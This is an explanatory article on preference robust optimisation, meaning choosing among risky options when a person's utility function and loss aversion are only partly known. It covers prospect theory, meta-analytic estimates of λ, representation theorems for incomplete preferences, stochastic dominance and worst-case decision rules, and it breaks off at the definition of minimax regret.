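# Preference robust optimisation: choosing well when attitudes to gains and losses are not fully known

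## What does it mean for preferences over gains and losses to be ambiguous?

In the literature on preference robust optimisation (PRO), a person's preferences are ambiguous when more than one function fits what is known about their attitude to gains and losses, and these functions lead to different best options. PRO is a method from decision theory and operations research for choosing among risky options on behalf of someone whose attitude is only partly known. For example, an investor may want advice on how to split savings between funds. Standard theory would have the adviser write down one function for the investor's attitude to risk and compute the best split from it. Usually the adviser doesn't know that function, because the investor has answered only a few questions and many functions fit the answers. PRO keeps all of these functions, scores each option by its value under the least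 favourable one, and recommends the option with the highest score.

### Lotteries and utility

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An even chance of 100 or nothing is a lottery, and so, trivially, is 40 for certain. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, gives each outcome x a number u(x) and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

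$$E[u] = p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + \dots + p_nu(x_n)$$

The shape of the person's utility function u expresses their attitude to risk. Suppose u(x) = √x. The even chance of 100 or nothing has expected utility ½·10 + ½·0 = 5. A sure 25 also has utility 5, so this person finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure 25, although it pays 50 on average. The sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as a lottery is its certainty equivalent. A person whose certainty equivalent is below the average payoff is risk-averse. This person is risk-averse because √x is concave, which means that each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Under a convex function such as u(x) = x², each further unit adds more, so the certainty equivalent of the same lottery rises to about 71 and the person is risk-seeking.

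The scale and the zero of a utility function u are arbitrary, because doubling every value of u, or adding 7 to it, changes no ranking. Analysts therefore fix the function's value at two outcomes, a step called normalisation. *Robust Decision Making using a General Utility Set* (Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra, 2012) gives the worst possible outcome the value 0 and the best the value 1. On that scale, u(x) is the probability that makes a person indifferent between receiving x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst outcome otherwise. In principle, an adviser could recover the whole function by asking the person for this probability at every amount of money. In practice, that would take too many questions, and people find even a few of them hard to answer consistently.

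### Gains, losses and the reference point

In the textbook version of the theory, the outcomes are levels of final wealth and u is concave throughout. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky reported choices that do not fit this version. They offered 95 people a hypothetical choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent of them took the sure sum. With the signs reversed, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the lottery loses more on average (3,200). A function that is concave everywhere cannot produce the second choice.

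Prospect theory, their alternative, counts outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, often the person's present position, which here has the value 0. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the function a form that many later studies adopted:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With exponents α and β below 1, the curve is concave for gains and convex for losses, which is why researchers call it S-shaped. The factor λ measures loss aversion. When λ exceeds 1, a loss weighs more than an equal gain, and the curve has a kink at zero.

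To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose, over three one-hour sessions, between lotteries and series of sure amounts. The median exponent was 0.88 for gains and for losses alike, and the median λ was 2.25. At those values a gain of 100 is worth about 57.5 and a loss of 100 about −129.5. An even chance of 100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of about 45.5, a little under its average of 50, so the person is mildly risk-averse. An even chance of losing 100 or nothing is as bad as a sure loss of 45.5, and the person would rather run the risk than pay 50. (A curve this slight does not by itself account for the 92 per cent above. Prospect theory gets the rest from people's distorted weighing of probabilities, which the basic form of PRO leaves out.)

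The factor λ cancels out of any comparison between lotteries that involve only losses, so an adviser can learn about it only from lotteries that mix gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how large a gain would make an even chance of a given loss acceptable. The median answer was 202 for a loss of 100 and 61 for a loss of 25.

A normalised utility function can represent loss aversion. Hu and colleagues describe an investor, John, who puts one dollar into index funds and may end with anything from nothing to two dollars. His reference point is the dollar he started with, and he weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. With u(0) = 0 and u(2) = 1, keeping the dollar has utility 2/3, so losing it lowers his utility by 2/3 and doubling it raises his utility by 1/3.

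### How well does anyone know λ?

Analysts have often used 2.25 as a fixed value for λ. Research since 1992 gives a better estimate of the average but much less confidence about any particular person's λ. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean λ at 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. That interval is narrow because it concerns only the mean, while the estimates themselves vary widely. In the working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) reported that the middle half of the estimates ranged from 1.34 to 2.375 and the full set from 0.04 to 23.46. Differences in study design (subjects, rewards, method of questioning) accounted for only 14.4 per cent of the variance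 between observations. Two earlier and smaller meta-analyses found averages of 1.31, for lotteries mixing gains and losses, and 1.49, for consumers' choices among brands.

Estimates of λ vary partly because it is defined in different ways. It can be the ratio of the value of losing one unit of money to the value of gaining one, or the ratio of the value function's slopes just below and just above zero, and the two may differ. If the exponents for gains and losses, α and β, differ, the first ratio also depends on the currency unit. For example, if α is larger than β by 0.1, counting in cents rather than dollars multiplies λ by about 1.6. A statement such as "λ is at most 2" therefore has a definite meaning only once the rest of the function is specified.

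People also differ by more than the early experiments suggested. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) surveyed representative samples of US adults, using real payments. The main sample of 1,000 could choose between a lottery with an even chance of winning 10 dollars or losing 12, and getting nothing for certain. Sixty per cent took the lottery, which loses money on average, compared with 28 per cent of undergraduates in Pittsburgh. The study then estimated each person's λ from twenty choices, which a computer selected one at a time based on earlier answers. λ was below 1 for 57 per cent of the adults. A third had a λ under 0.57, and another third had one over 1.23.

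This is hard to reconcile with a mean near 2, especially since Brown and colleagues found higher estimates in general-population samples than in student samples. Chapman and colleagues suggest that the questions explain the gap. An earlier Dutch survey with a high median offered participants 56 lotteries, none with a negative average payoff, and without such lotteries a researcher can hardly detect someone who weighs losses lightly. The American respondents were not simply fond of gambling, since only 39 per cent preferred an even chance of 15 dollars or nothing to a sure 5.90. The difference in questions is a plausible explanation, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the people.

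Laboratory subjects also differ in their attitudes to losses. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, inferred these attitudes in two experiments. The first used how much tedious transcription people would do at fixed and at uncertain rates of pay, and the second used their willingness to exchange goods. In both, about three quarters of the subjects were loss-averse and one quarter weighed gains more heavily than losses.

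Measuring the individual directly only partly resolves the ambiguity. When Chapman and colleagues repeated a ten-question version after six months, the two sets of λ estimates correlated at 0.38.

The curvature is no better settled. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found average exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, compared with the 1992 estimate of 0.88. Lowering the exponent for gains from 0.88 to 0.67 reduces the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 100 or nothing from 45.5 to about 36. An adviser who uses published averages is therefore guessing at both the curvature and the kink, and the client may not match either average.

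### Unknown preferences and unknown probabilities

In its basic form, PRO takes probabilities as given and deals with ambiguity about preferences, but to most decision theorists "ambiguity" suggests unknown probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg observed that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with red and green balls in unknown proportions. If a ticket pays 100 for a red ball, and the share of red balls is somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent, the average payoff is anywhere from 30 to 70, whoever holds the ticket. By contrast, a fair coin toss for a gain of 100 or a loss of 50 has exact probabilities and an average payoff of 25, but whether it is worth accepting depends on the person's preferences. Someone with λ = 1 should accept it, while someone with λ = 2.5 should decline.

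The mathematics of the two problems is nevertheless close. A normalised utility function rises from 0 to 1, just as a cumulative distribution function does (the function that gives, for each t, the probability that a random quantity is at most t). So one can read u(t) as the probability that some random target ζ is no higher than t. If ω is the outcome of a lottery and the target is independent of it, then

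$$E[u(\omega)] = \Pr(\omega \ge \zeta)$$

and expected utility is the probability of reaching the target. Take u(x) = √x/10 on amounts from 0 to 100. A sure 25 reaches the target with probability ½. The even chance of 100 or nothing does too, since 100 always reaches it and 0 never does. Hu and Mehrotra (2015), in *Robust decision making over a set of random targets or risk-averse utilities*, use this equivalence to treat doubt about a utility function as doubt about the distribution of a target. That puts the large existing stock of methods for unknown distributions at the service of unknown preferences. The target may be no more than a device: the client need not have one in mind.

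The doubt itself can have two sources. The client may have a definite utility function that the adviser has not managed to elicit, or may never have settled how bad a loss of 50 would be. The basic model treats both cases alike, although only in the first is there a true function waiting to be found. (A separate theory, of incomplete preferences, deals with the second.)

### The basic model

The ambiguity set, U, is the set of all utility functions consistent with what is known about the decision maker. PRO then solves

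$$\max_{x \in X}\ \min_{u \in U}\ E[u(h(x,\xi))]$$

Here x is the decision, such as the share of savings to put in each fund, and X is the set of possible decisions. The symbol ξ stands for random quantities that become known only after the decision, such as the funds' returns, and has a known distribution. The function h gives the outcome of x and ξ as a gain or loss in money. E is the average over ξ.

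The inner minimum in the formula is the smallest expected utility that a decision x has under any u in U. This is the decision's worst-case value, and the function that produces it is the worst-case utility function for x, which may differ from one decision to another. The outer maximum selects the decision in X with the highest worst-case value. Whichever member of U describes the client, the expected utility of that decision is at least this value. Taking the minimum is not a prediction that the client has the least convenient preferences in the set.

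If U contains a single function, the inner minimum disappears and the problem becomes ordinary expected utility maximisation. Enlarging U either lowers the best worst-case value or leaves it unchanged. Hu and colleagues treat the drop as the harm from increased ambiguity. On this measure, learning enough to shrink the set again is worth at most the same amount.

The idea of judging lotteries by their worst-case utility is older than the name PRO. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, trace it to Maccheroni, who modelled a cautious person whose evaluation of the outcomes is unclear. PRO as a practical method dates from two papers that were in print by 2015. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (2014), Armbruster and Delage build U from the client's stated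 preferences between particular lotteries and from general conditions such as risk aversion or an S-shape, and show how to compute the answer. In the other paper, Hu and Mehrotra place upper and lower bounds on a concave utility function and on its slope, and reduce a discretised version of the problem to a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Concavity rules out risk-seeking over losses. The model of Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra drops concavity and allows any increasing function, but its solution is harder to compute.

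### An example with one unknown number

The smallest useful case has two options and one unknown. Let utility be x for gains and λx for losses, with no curvature, and suppose the adviser knows only that λ lies between 1 and 2.5. The client must choose one of two lotteries. Bet A is an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 50, and bet B an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 15. Their expected utilities are

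$$A:\ \tfrac12(100) - \tfrac12(50\lambda) = 50 - 25\lambda \qquad B:\ \tfrac12(50) - \tfrac12(15\lambda) = 25 - 7.5\lambda$$

In the notation above, X = {A, B}, ξ is the toss of the coin, and U contains one function for each λ from 1 to 2.5.

| λ | Value of A | Value of B | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 17.5 | A |
| 1.2 | 20 | 16 | A |
| 1.43 | 14.3 | 14.3 | equal |
| 1.955 | 1.1 | 10.3 | B |
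| 2.5 | −12.5 | 6.25 | B |

The two bets tie where 50 − 25λ = 25 − 7.5λ, which gives λ = 25/17.5, or about 1.43. A is better for smaller λ and B for larger λ. Since the range from 1 to 2.5 includes values on both sides, the adviser can't tell which bet is better for the client. PRO chooses the bet with the better worst case. Both bets lose value as λ rises, so both are at their worst at λ = 2.5, where A is worth −12.5 and B is worth 6.25, and the robust choice is B. A client with λ = 2.5 would find A as bad as a sure loss of 5 and would do better to refuse it.

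If the client's λ is in fact 1, choosing B gives up 7.5 of the 25 that A would have been worth. This loss from guarding against preferences the person does not have is called conservatism, and it grows if the range leaves out people it should include. The survey by Chapman and colleagues suggests that a lower limit of 1 excludes about half of US adults. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would not change the recommendation, because the worst case is at the upper limit, but a client with λ = 0.5 would give up 16.25 by choosing B.

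Information about the upper end of the range, by contrast, can change the recommendation. Suppose the client would accept an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 50. Then ½·60 − ½·50λ is at least 0, so λ is at most 1.2. The worst cases are now 20 for A and 16 for B, so the robust choice switches to A. That one answer has raised the best worst-case value from 6.25 to 20. With λ between 1 and 1.2, A also beats B at every value in the range, so the adviser could recommend it without a worst-case rule. The rule is needed to choose between these two bets only when 1.43 lies inside the range.

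## When can a person be described by a set of utility functions?

Under the unanimity rule, an adviser recommends lottery p over lottery q if every function in the ambiguity set U gives p at least as high an expected utility. The adviser needs no worst-case rule in these cases, but the unanimity rule leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked. Apart from some complications with infinitely many outcomes, the preferences that fit the rule are those that satisfy all the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness, which requires every pair to be ranked.

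### Dropping completeness

Write p ≽ q for "p is at least as good as q". The standard theory assumes that a person's preferences between lotteries have four properties:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: p ≽ q exactly when a lottery that yields p with some probability, and r otherwise, is at least as good as the lottery that yields q with that probability, and r otherwise.
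- Continuity: if lotteries p₁, p₂, … approach p, lotteries q₁, q₂, … approach q, and each pₙ ≽ qₙ, then p ≽ q.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, found it "very dubious" whether the idealisation of completeness was appropriate (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Aumann (1962) developed the first systematic theory without this axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought all the axioms described real people inaccurately, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

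Having no preference between two bets is different from being indifferent between them. A person who has to choose between the earlier bets A and B will pick one, but that doesn't show that they prefer it or are indifferent. If the client were indifferent, adding 1 to both outcomes of B would make them prefer B. But suppose the client judges bets by every λ from 1 to 2.5. The improved B is worth 25.5 − 7λ, which falls from 18.5 to 8 over that range, while A falls from 25 to −12.5. A is therefore worth more at λ = 1 and less at λ = 2.5, so the client still has no preference between A and the improved B.

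### The representation theorem

Aumann's theory keeps a single utility function but uses it in one direction only. If the person prefers p to q, then p has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility does not imply a preference. Such a function can't show an adviser which pairs the person leaves unranked. (The theory also needed a repair. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one theorem was false as stated, and that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one.)

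In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok obtained a result that works in both directions, by using a set of functions instead of one. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates it. Take lotteries over a bounded range of money. A person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

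$$p \succsim q \iff E_p[u] \ge E_q[u] \ \text{ for all } u \in U$$

Any set U generates preferences with these properties, as is easy to check. The converse, that every such preference comes from some set, is harder to prove and uses a geometric argument. By independence, whether p ≽ q depends only on the difference p − q, that is, on how much more or less likely p makes each outcome. Favourable differences remain favourable when added together or scaled up, so they form a convex cone, and continuity means that the cone includes its boundary. A closed convex cone is the region where a collection of linear inequalities all hold. Each inequality has the form "the sum of u(x) times the change in the probability of x is at least 0", and the numbers u(x) are a utility function.

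With three outcomes, two numbers are enough to describe the set. Suppose a client can stay at 0 or take a gamble that gains 100 with probability q and loses 50 otherwise. In the one-parameter model of the last section, the gamble is worth 100q − 50λ(1 − q). Someone with λ = 1 accepts it once q reaches 1/3, and someone with λ = 2.5 accepts it once q reaches 5/9. A client whose set includes every λ from 1 to 2.5 accepts the gamble when q is above 5/9, declines it when q is below 1/3, and has no preference when q is between the two. If the client's preferences were complete, the two thresholds would be equal.

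The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok left open whether it holds for lotteries with finitely many possible results drawn from an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti proved that it does if the outcomes can be listed one after another, as sums in whole cents can, and that it fails for some preferences if they cannot. McCarthy and colleagues found a similar boundary in a more abstract setting. These failures matter little to an adviser, because real sums of money come in whole cents, and the 2004 theorem, which assumes a stronger form of continuity, covers a continuous but bounded range.

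Independence is a more serious problem because people who distort probabilities violate it, and no set of utility functions describes them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) argues that people with incomplete preferences should not obey it, starting from the principle that anyone who prefers lottery p to lottery q must prefer some outcome of p to some outcome of q. The unanimity rule can violate this principle. Suppose a person judges by two utility functions, which give a career in music 3 and 0, a career in law 0 and 3, and a career in teaching 1 and 1. A coin toss between music and law averages 1.5 under both functions, so the person prefers the toss to teaching, yet prefers neither music nor law to teaching. The objection depends on outcomes that the person cannot rank. It does not apply when the outcomes are sums of money and more is always better, because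 p can then be preferred to q only if p's highest payoff exceeds q's lowest.

### How far the set is unique

Different sets can generate the same preferences. The scale and zero of each function are arbitrary, and putting in an average of functions that are already there changes no comparison either: if p does at least as well as q under u and under v, it does so under any weighted average of the two. Leonetti's statement of the theorem shows that the freedom ends there. Two sets U and V represent the same preferences exactly when ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩, where

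$$\langle U\rangle = \text{closed convex hull of } \{\,a\,u + b : u \in U,\ a > 0,\ b \in \mathbb{R}\,\}$$

In the one-parameter model, every function with λ between 1 and 2.5 is a weighted average of the functions at λ = 1 and λ = 2.5, so those two functions generate the same preferences as the whole range.

Unlike the unanimous ranking, the robust choice can depend on how the utility functions are scaled. The last section valued a gain of x at x for every λ, and B was the robust choice over A. Suppose the adviser instead gives a loss of 50 the utility 0 and a gain of 100 the utility 1 for every λ. Then A is worth 0.5 for every λ, B is worth only 0.45 at λ = 1, and the robust choice is A. PRO therefore needs a normalisation that the axioms do not supply and the adviser has to justify.

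### What the functions stand for

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had in mind a person who is unsure of their own future tastes or attitude to risk. For such a person, U is only a way of writing down an incomplete ranking, and none of its members is the true utility function. If a client has no preference between A and B and picks A because the form requires an answer, an adviser who deletes every function that favours B would record a preference that the client doesn't have. The adviser may learn more by seeing whether the client keeps whichever bet they already hold. Leonetti notes that economists have linked incomplete preferences to this kind of attachment to the status quo.

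If the client instead has a complete ranking that the adviser has not fully learned, U is a set of candidates for the one true function, and truthful answers narrow it. The unanimity rule now gives the conclusions the adviser can safely draw, provided the true function is in U. Sets that generate the same ranking can also imply different things about the client. For example, a set containing only λ = 1 and λ = 2.5 gives the same unanimous recommendations as the full range between them, but it excludes a client whose λ is 1.7.

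The functions may also belong to different people, such as members of a family who invest together. Each function is then one person's true utility, and none is the family's. The unanimity rule becomes the Pareto criterion of welfare economics, which ranks p above q only if nobody prefers q. One member's answer is no reason to delete another member's function. The choice of scale also becomes harder to defend, because taking the minimum over U now means comparing different people's expected utilities, and the axioms provide no common unit for this comparison.

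Most work on PRO assumes that the client has a true but unknown utility function. We can say that the robust choice was worse for the client than the choice under their "true" utility only if we make that assumption.

### Stochastic dominance is the same rule

An adviser who has asked no questions can still apply unanimity by letting U contain every function of a certain shape. Economists call the resulting rules stochastic dominance. *Stochastic Dominance and Prospect Dominance with Subjective Weighting Functions* (Levy and Wiener, 1998) sets out several of them in this way. Let F and G be the cumulative distribution functions of two lotteries.

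If U contains all increasing functions, F dominates G exactly when F(t) ≤ G(t) at every t. This is first-order dominance, and it means that F is never more likely than G to fall at or below any given amount. If U contains only the increasing functions that are concave, the requirement is weaker. The area under F up to any point must be no larger than the area under G up to that point. This is second-order dominance, and it means that everyone who is risk-averse finds F at least as good as G.

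Levy and Wiener added a rule for the set of all S-shaped functions, which they called prospect dominance. F dominates G in this sense exactly when

$$\int_y^x [G(t)-F(t)]\,dt \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for all } y<0<x$$

To see why, we can break an S-shaped function into simple pieces, as Arvanitis, Scaillet and Topaloglou (2020) do in *Spanning analysis of stock market anomalies under Prospect Stochastic Dominance*. Any increasing concave curve over gains is a weighted combination of ramps that rise one for one from 0 to some gain x and are flat beyond it. Any increasing convex curve over losses is a weighted combination of ramps that are flat up to some loss y and then rise one for one to 0. Switching from G to F raises the expected value of a gain ramp by the area of G − F between 0 and x, and that of a loss ramp by the area between y and 0. The S-shape alone does not limit how heavily losses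 weigh against gains, so neither area may be negative, however large the other is. The integral condition contains both requirements because x or y can be arbitrarily close to 0.

Markowitz dominance uses reverse S-shaped utility functions, which are concave for losses and convex for gains. Levy and Levy proved the corresponding test in 2002. As stated in *Spanning Tests for Markowitz Stochastic Dominance* (Arvanitis, Scaillet and Topaloglou, 2018), for F to dominate G, the area under F must be no larger than the area under G from the far left up to any loss, and from any gain to the far right.

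People with S-shaped and reverse S-shaped utility functions can rank the same two lotteries in opposite orders. Suppose lottery C loses 100 with probability ¼, gains 50 with probability ½ and otherwise pays nothing, while lottery D loses 50 with probability ½, gains 100 with probability ¼ and otherwise pays nothing. C's losses are more spread out than D's and its gains are less spread out, so everyone with an S-shaped function prefers C, however strong their loss aversion, and everyone with a reverse S-shaped function prefers D. Levy and Levy argued from experiments that the reverse shape fits people better. Baucells and Heukamp (2006), in *Stochastic Dominance and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, ran their own experiments and rejected that shape once they allowed for the way people distort probabilities.

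Unanimity over sets this large can still be useful when there are many options. Arvanitis and colleagues' 2020 study tested 18 well-known stock-market strategies, using returns from 1974 to 2016, and found that many of them, when added individually to a standard menu of portfolios, would benefit any investor with an S-shaped function. Xu and Liesiö (2026), in *Optimization models for cumulative prospect theory under incomplete preference information*, search a whole space of portfolios for one that every such investor prefers to a given benchmark. To shorten the search, they use the fact that, for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, the areas need checking only from 0 to each gain of the supposedly worse lottery, and from each loss of the supposedly better one to 0.

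### An even chance of ±50 or of ±100

Suppose a client with an S-shaped utility function must choose between an even chance of gaining or losing 50 and an even chance of gaining or losing 100. Neither bet dominates the other, because the larger one has better gains but worse losses. For ±50 to dominate, the area under its distribution function between 0 and 100 must be no larger than the area for ±100, but it is 75 compared with 50. For ±100 to dominate, its area between −100 and 0 must be no larger than that for ±50, but it is 50 compared with 25.

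| Rule | Functions in U | ±50 or ±100 | C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | increasing | unranked | unranked |
| Second-order | increasing and concave | ±50 | unranked |
| Prospect | S-shaped | unranked | C |
| Markowitz | reverse S-shaped | unranked | D |

Under any utility function, the client prefers ±100 exactly when

$$u(100)-u(50) \ >\ u(-50)-u(-100)$$

That is, moving from a gain of 50 to a gain of 100 must matter more than moving from a loss of 50 to a loss of 100. An S-shape makes each of these changes matter less than an equal change nearer to 0 on the same side, but it doesn't determine which of the two matters more.

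More information may settle the question, but some facts that seem relevant will not. For example, learning that the client would turn down both bets if allowed does not show that the client prefers the smaller one. Suppose u takes the values −100, −70, 0, 50 and 90 at −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100, with straight lines between them. This function is S-shaped, and it gives ±50 an expected utility of −10 and ±100 one of −5. The client would refuse both bets, but if forced to take one would choose ±100, because a loss of 50 already carries most of the disutility of a loss of 100.

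A stronger assumption is that the client's curve is at least as steep at every loss as at the equal gain. That makes ±50 at least as good. In the one-parameter model, this means that λ is at least 1, which is false for more than half of the US adults Chapman and colleagues surveyed. An adviser who builds this assumption into U without asking gets a unanimous recommendation, but it may be wrong for clients whose λ is below 1.

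Without such a fact, the adviser needs a further rule for lotteries that the functions in U rank differently. PRO's worst-case rule is one. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) uses another, which values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent across the functions in U.

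## Should the worst case be measured in utility, in money or in regret?

An adviser who judges each option by its least favourable case still has to choose a unit for the comparison. The basic PRO model uses expected utility. The adviser could instead compare certainty equivalents, which are sums of money, or regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available. The adviser could also use no common unit and require only that the chosen option beat a benchmark under every function in U. These rules can lead to different recommendations from the same ambiguity set, even when the client has only two options.

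### The lowest expected utility

The basic model gives a lottery p the value

$$V(p)=\min_{u\in U}E_p[u]$$

and recommends the option with the highest value. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, worked out which preferences have this form. A person who has them ranks every pair of lotteries but can violate the independence axiom. According to *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, two weaker conditions do most of the work in its place.

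Ranking lotteries by their worst-case expected utility satisfies convexity, which means that a random mixture of two equally good lotteries is at least as good as either. Suppose one utility function gives lottery p an expected utility of 0.2 and lottery q 0.8, and another gives p 0.8 and q 0.2. Each lottery has a worst-case expected utility of 0.2, but a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 0.5 under both functions.

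The other condition is that mixing each of two lotteries with the best possible outcome, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. The rule satisfies this condition when every function in U gives the best outcome the same utility, as normalised functions do. If that utility is 1, a mixture that yields p with probability α and the best outcome otherwise is worth αV(p) + 1 − α, which increases with V(p).

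### The pull towards risk neutrality

Armbruster and Delage warned that worst-case expected utility leans towards risk neutrality. The effect is easiest to see when the adviser knows only that the client is risk-averse. Let U contain every increasing concave function on amounts from 0 to 100 with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. A concave curve never lies below the straight line joining its end points, so u(x) is at least x/100. For a lottery p with average payoff m, this gives

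$$E_p[u]\ \ge\ \frac{m}{100}$$

The straight line u(x) = x/100 is in U, and under it the two sides are equal. It is therefore the worst-case utility function for every lottery, so the rule ranks lotteries by their average payoff. The adviser knows only that the client dislikes risk, yet the recommendation suits someone who is indifferent to it.

For example, suppose the client can have a sure 45 or an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble has expected utility 0.5 under every function in U. The sure 45 has a worst-case utility of 0.45, so the adviser recommends the gamble. But a client whose utility function is √x/10 would value the sure 45 at 0.67 and be much worse off with the gamble.

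Asking questions reduces the bias but does not remove it. If the client says that the sure 45 is at least as good as the gamble, then u(45) is at least 0.5. The lowest concave function that fits this answer has two straight segments, one rising to 0.5 at 45 and the other to 1 at 100. The adviser now gets the original choice right but still treats the client as risk-neutral between 0 and 45. The adviser would therefore recommend an even chance of 45 or nothing over a sure 22.

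The bias comes from normalising utility at 0 and 100, which in effect measures every option against reference lotteries that pay 100 with some probability and nothing otherwise. An option's worst-case utility is the winning probability of the best reference lottery that it is certain to match. The even chance of 100 is a reference lottery, so its value is exactly 0.5 whatever the client's attitude to risk. The value of a sure 45 depends on that attitude, which is not fully known, and the worst case uses the lowest value the sure 45 could have.

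A different normalisation can reverse the result, as it did for bets A and B. Suppose the adviser sets u(0) = 0 and u(45) = 1, so that the sure 45 is worth 1. The gamble is worth half of u(100), and this half may be barely above 0.5 because a concave function can be almost flat beyond 45. The adviser would now recommend the sure sum, despite having learned nothing new about the client.

### The lowest certainty equivalent

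Cautious expected utility avoids this problem by converting every lottery into money before taking the worst case:

$$V(p)=\inf_{u\in U}c(p,u),\qquad c(p,u)=u^{-1}(E_p[u])$$

Here c(p,u) is the certainty equivalent of p under u, and the infimum is the smallest certainty equivalent or, if there is no smallest, the value they approach from above. Rescaling a utility function does not change its certainty equivalents, so the normalisation no longer matters.

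When the worst case is measured in money, doubt about the client's preferences counts against the gamble. For any small sum c, U contains a concave function that rises steeply to 0.5 at c and then slowly to 1 at 100. Under that function, the even chance of 100 is worth only c. As c shrinks, the gamble's certainty equivalent falls towards 0, so the sure 45 has the better worst case.

The preferences that fit this rule are complete, transitive and continuous, favour more money over less, and satisfy negative certainty independence. This axiom requires that if a lottery p is at least as good as a sure x, it stays at least as good when both are mixed with any third lottery. Someone who prefers the sure x, however, may switch to p once neither option is certain. More than half of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects made this kind of switch. They preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000,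 but also preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory does not allow this switch, because the second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four.

*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* reproduces the switch with only two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8, by valuing each option at its lowest certainty equivalent. For an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, the first function gives the lowest, 2,904, so a certain 3,000 is preferred. When both probabilities are divided by four, the second function gives the lowest values, 535 for the chance of 4,000 and 530 for the chance of 3,000, so the preference reverses. Worst-case expected utility cannot produce the switch if every function has u(0) = 0, because dividing the probabilities by four then divides both values by four and leaves their order unchanged.

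The same paper derives the rule from incomplete preferences. If a person follows the unanimity rule over U and takes the sure sum whenever that rule leaves it unranked against a lottery, only one complete ranking extends this behaviour. It ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent over U. Worst-case expected utility is also cautious, but it follows from favouring a reference lottery, which gives the best outcome with probability r and the worst otherwise, whenever the unanimity rule leaves it unranked against another lottery. A lottery is unanimously at least as good as the reference lottery exactly when its lowest expected utility is at least r.

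The main objection to the money version is that it can favour certainty too strongly. When U contains every increasing concave function, the worst-case certainty equivalent of any lottery approaches its lowest payoff, however unlikely that payoff is. A 99 per cent chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, then ranks below a sure 1. The rule gives usable advice only when the adviser knows more about the client's preferences.

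### Beating a benchmark

Armbruster and Delage also consider a model that needs no common unit. The adviser chooses a benchmark Z, such as the client's present portfolio, and solves

$$\max_{x\in X}\ E[h(x,\xi)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[u(h(x,\xi))]\ \ge\ E[u(Z)]\ \text{ for all } u\in U$$

The constraint applies the last section's unanimity rule to the option and the benchmark Z. It compares the two under one function at a time, so the adviser can rescale each function separately without affecting the answer. Whatever the client's function is, the recommended option is at least as good as Z. If Z is one of the options, at least one option always satisfies the constraint.

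The adviser needs a separate objective, here the average payoff, to choose among the options that satisfy the constraint, and the choice can depend heavily on the benchmark. In the earlier example, the options are a sure 45 and an even chance of 100, and U contains all increasing concave functions. If the benchmark is a sure 40, only the sure 45 passes, because some risk-averse people would prefer 40 to the gamble. If the benchmark is an even chance of 80 or nothing, both options pass, and the adviser chooses the gamble because its average payoff is higher. The guarantee is worth little to the client unless they care about matching the benchmark.

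### The smallest possible regret

The regret of an option under a utility function u is the expected utility of the best available option under u, minus that of the option itself. Minimax regret recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \max_{u\in U}\ \max_{y\in X}\ \big(E[u(h(y,\xi))]-E[u(h(x,\xi))]\big)$$

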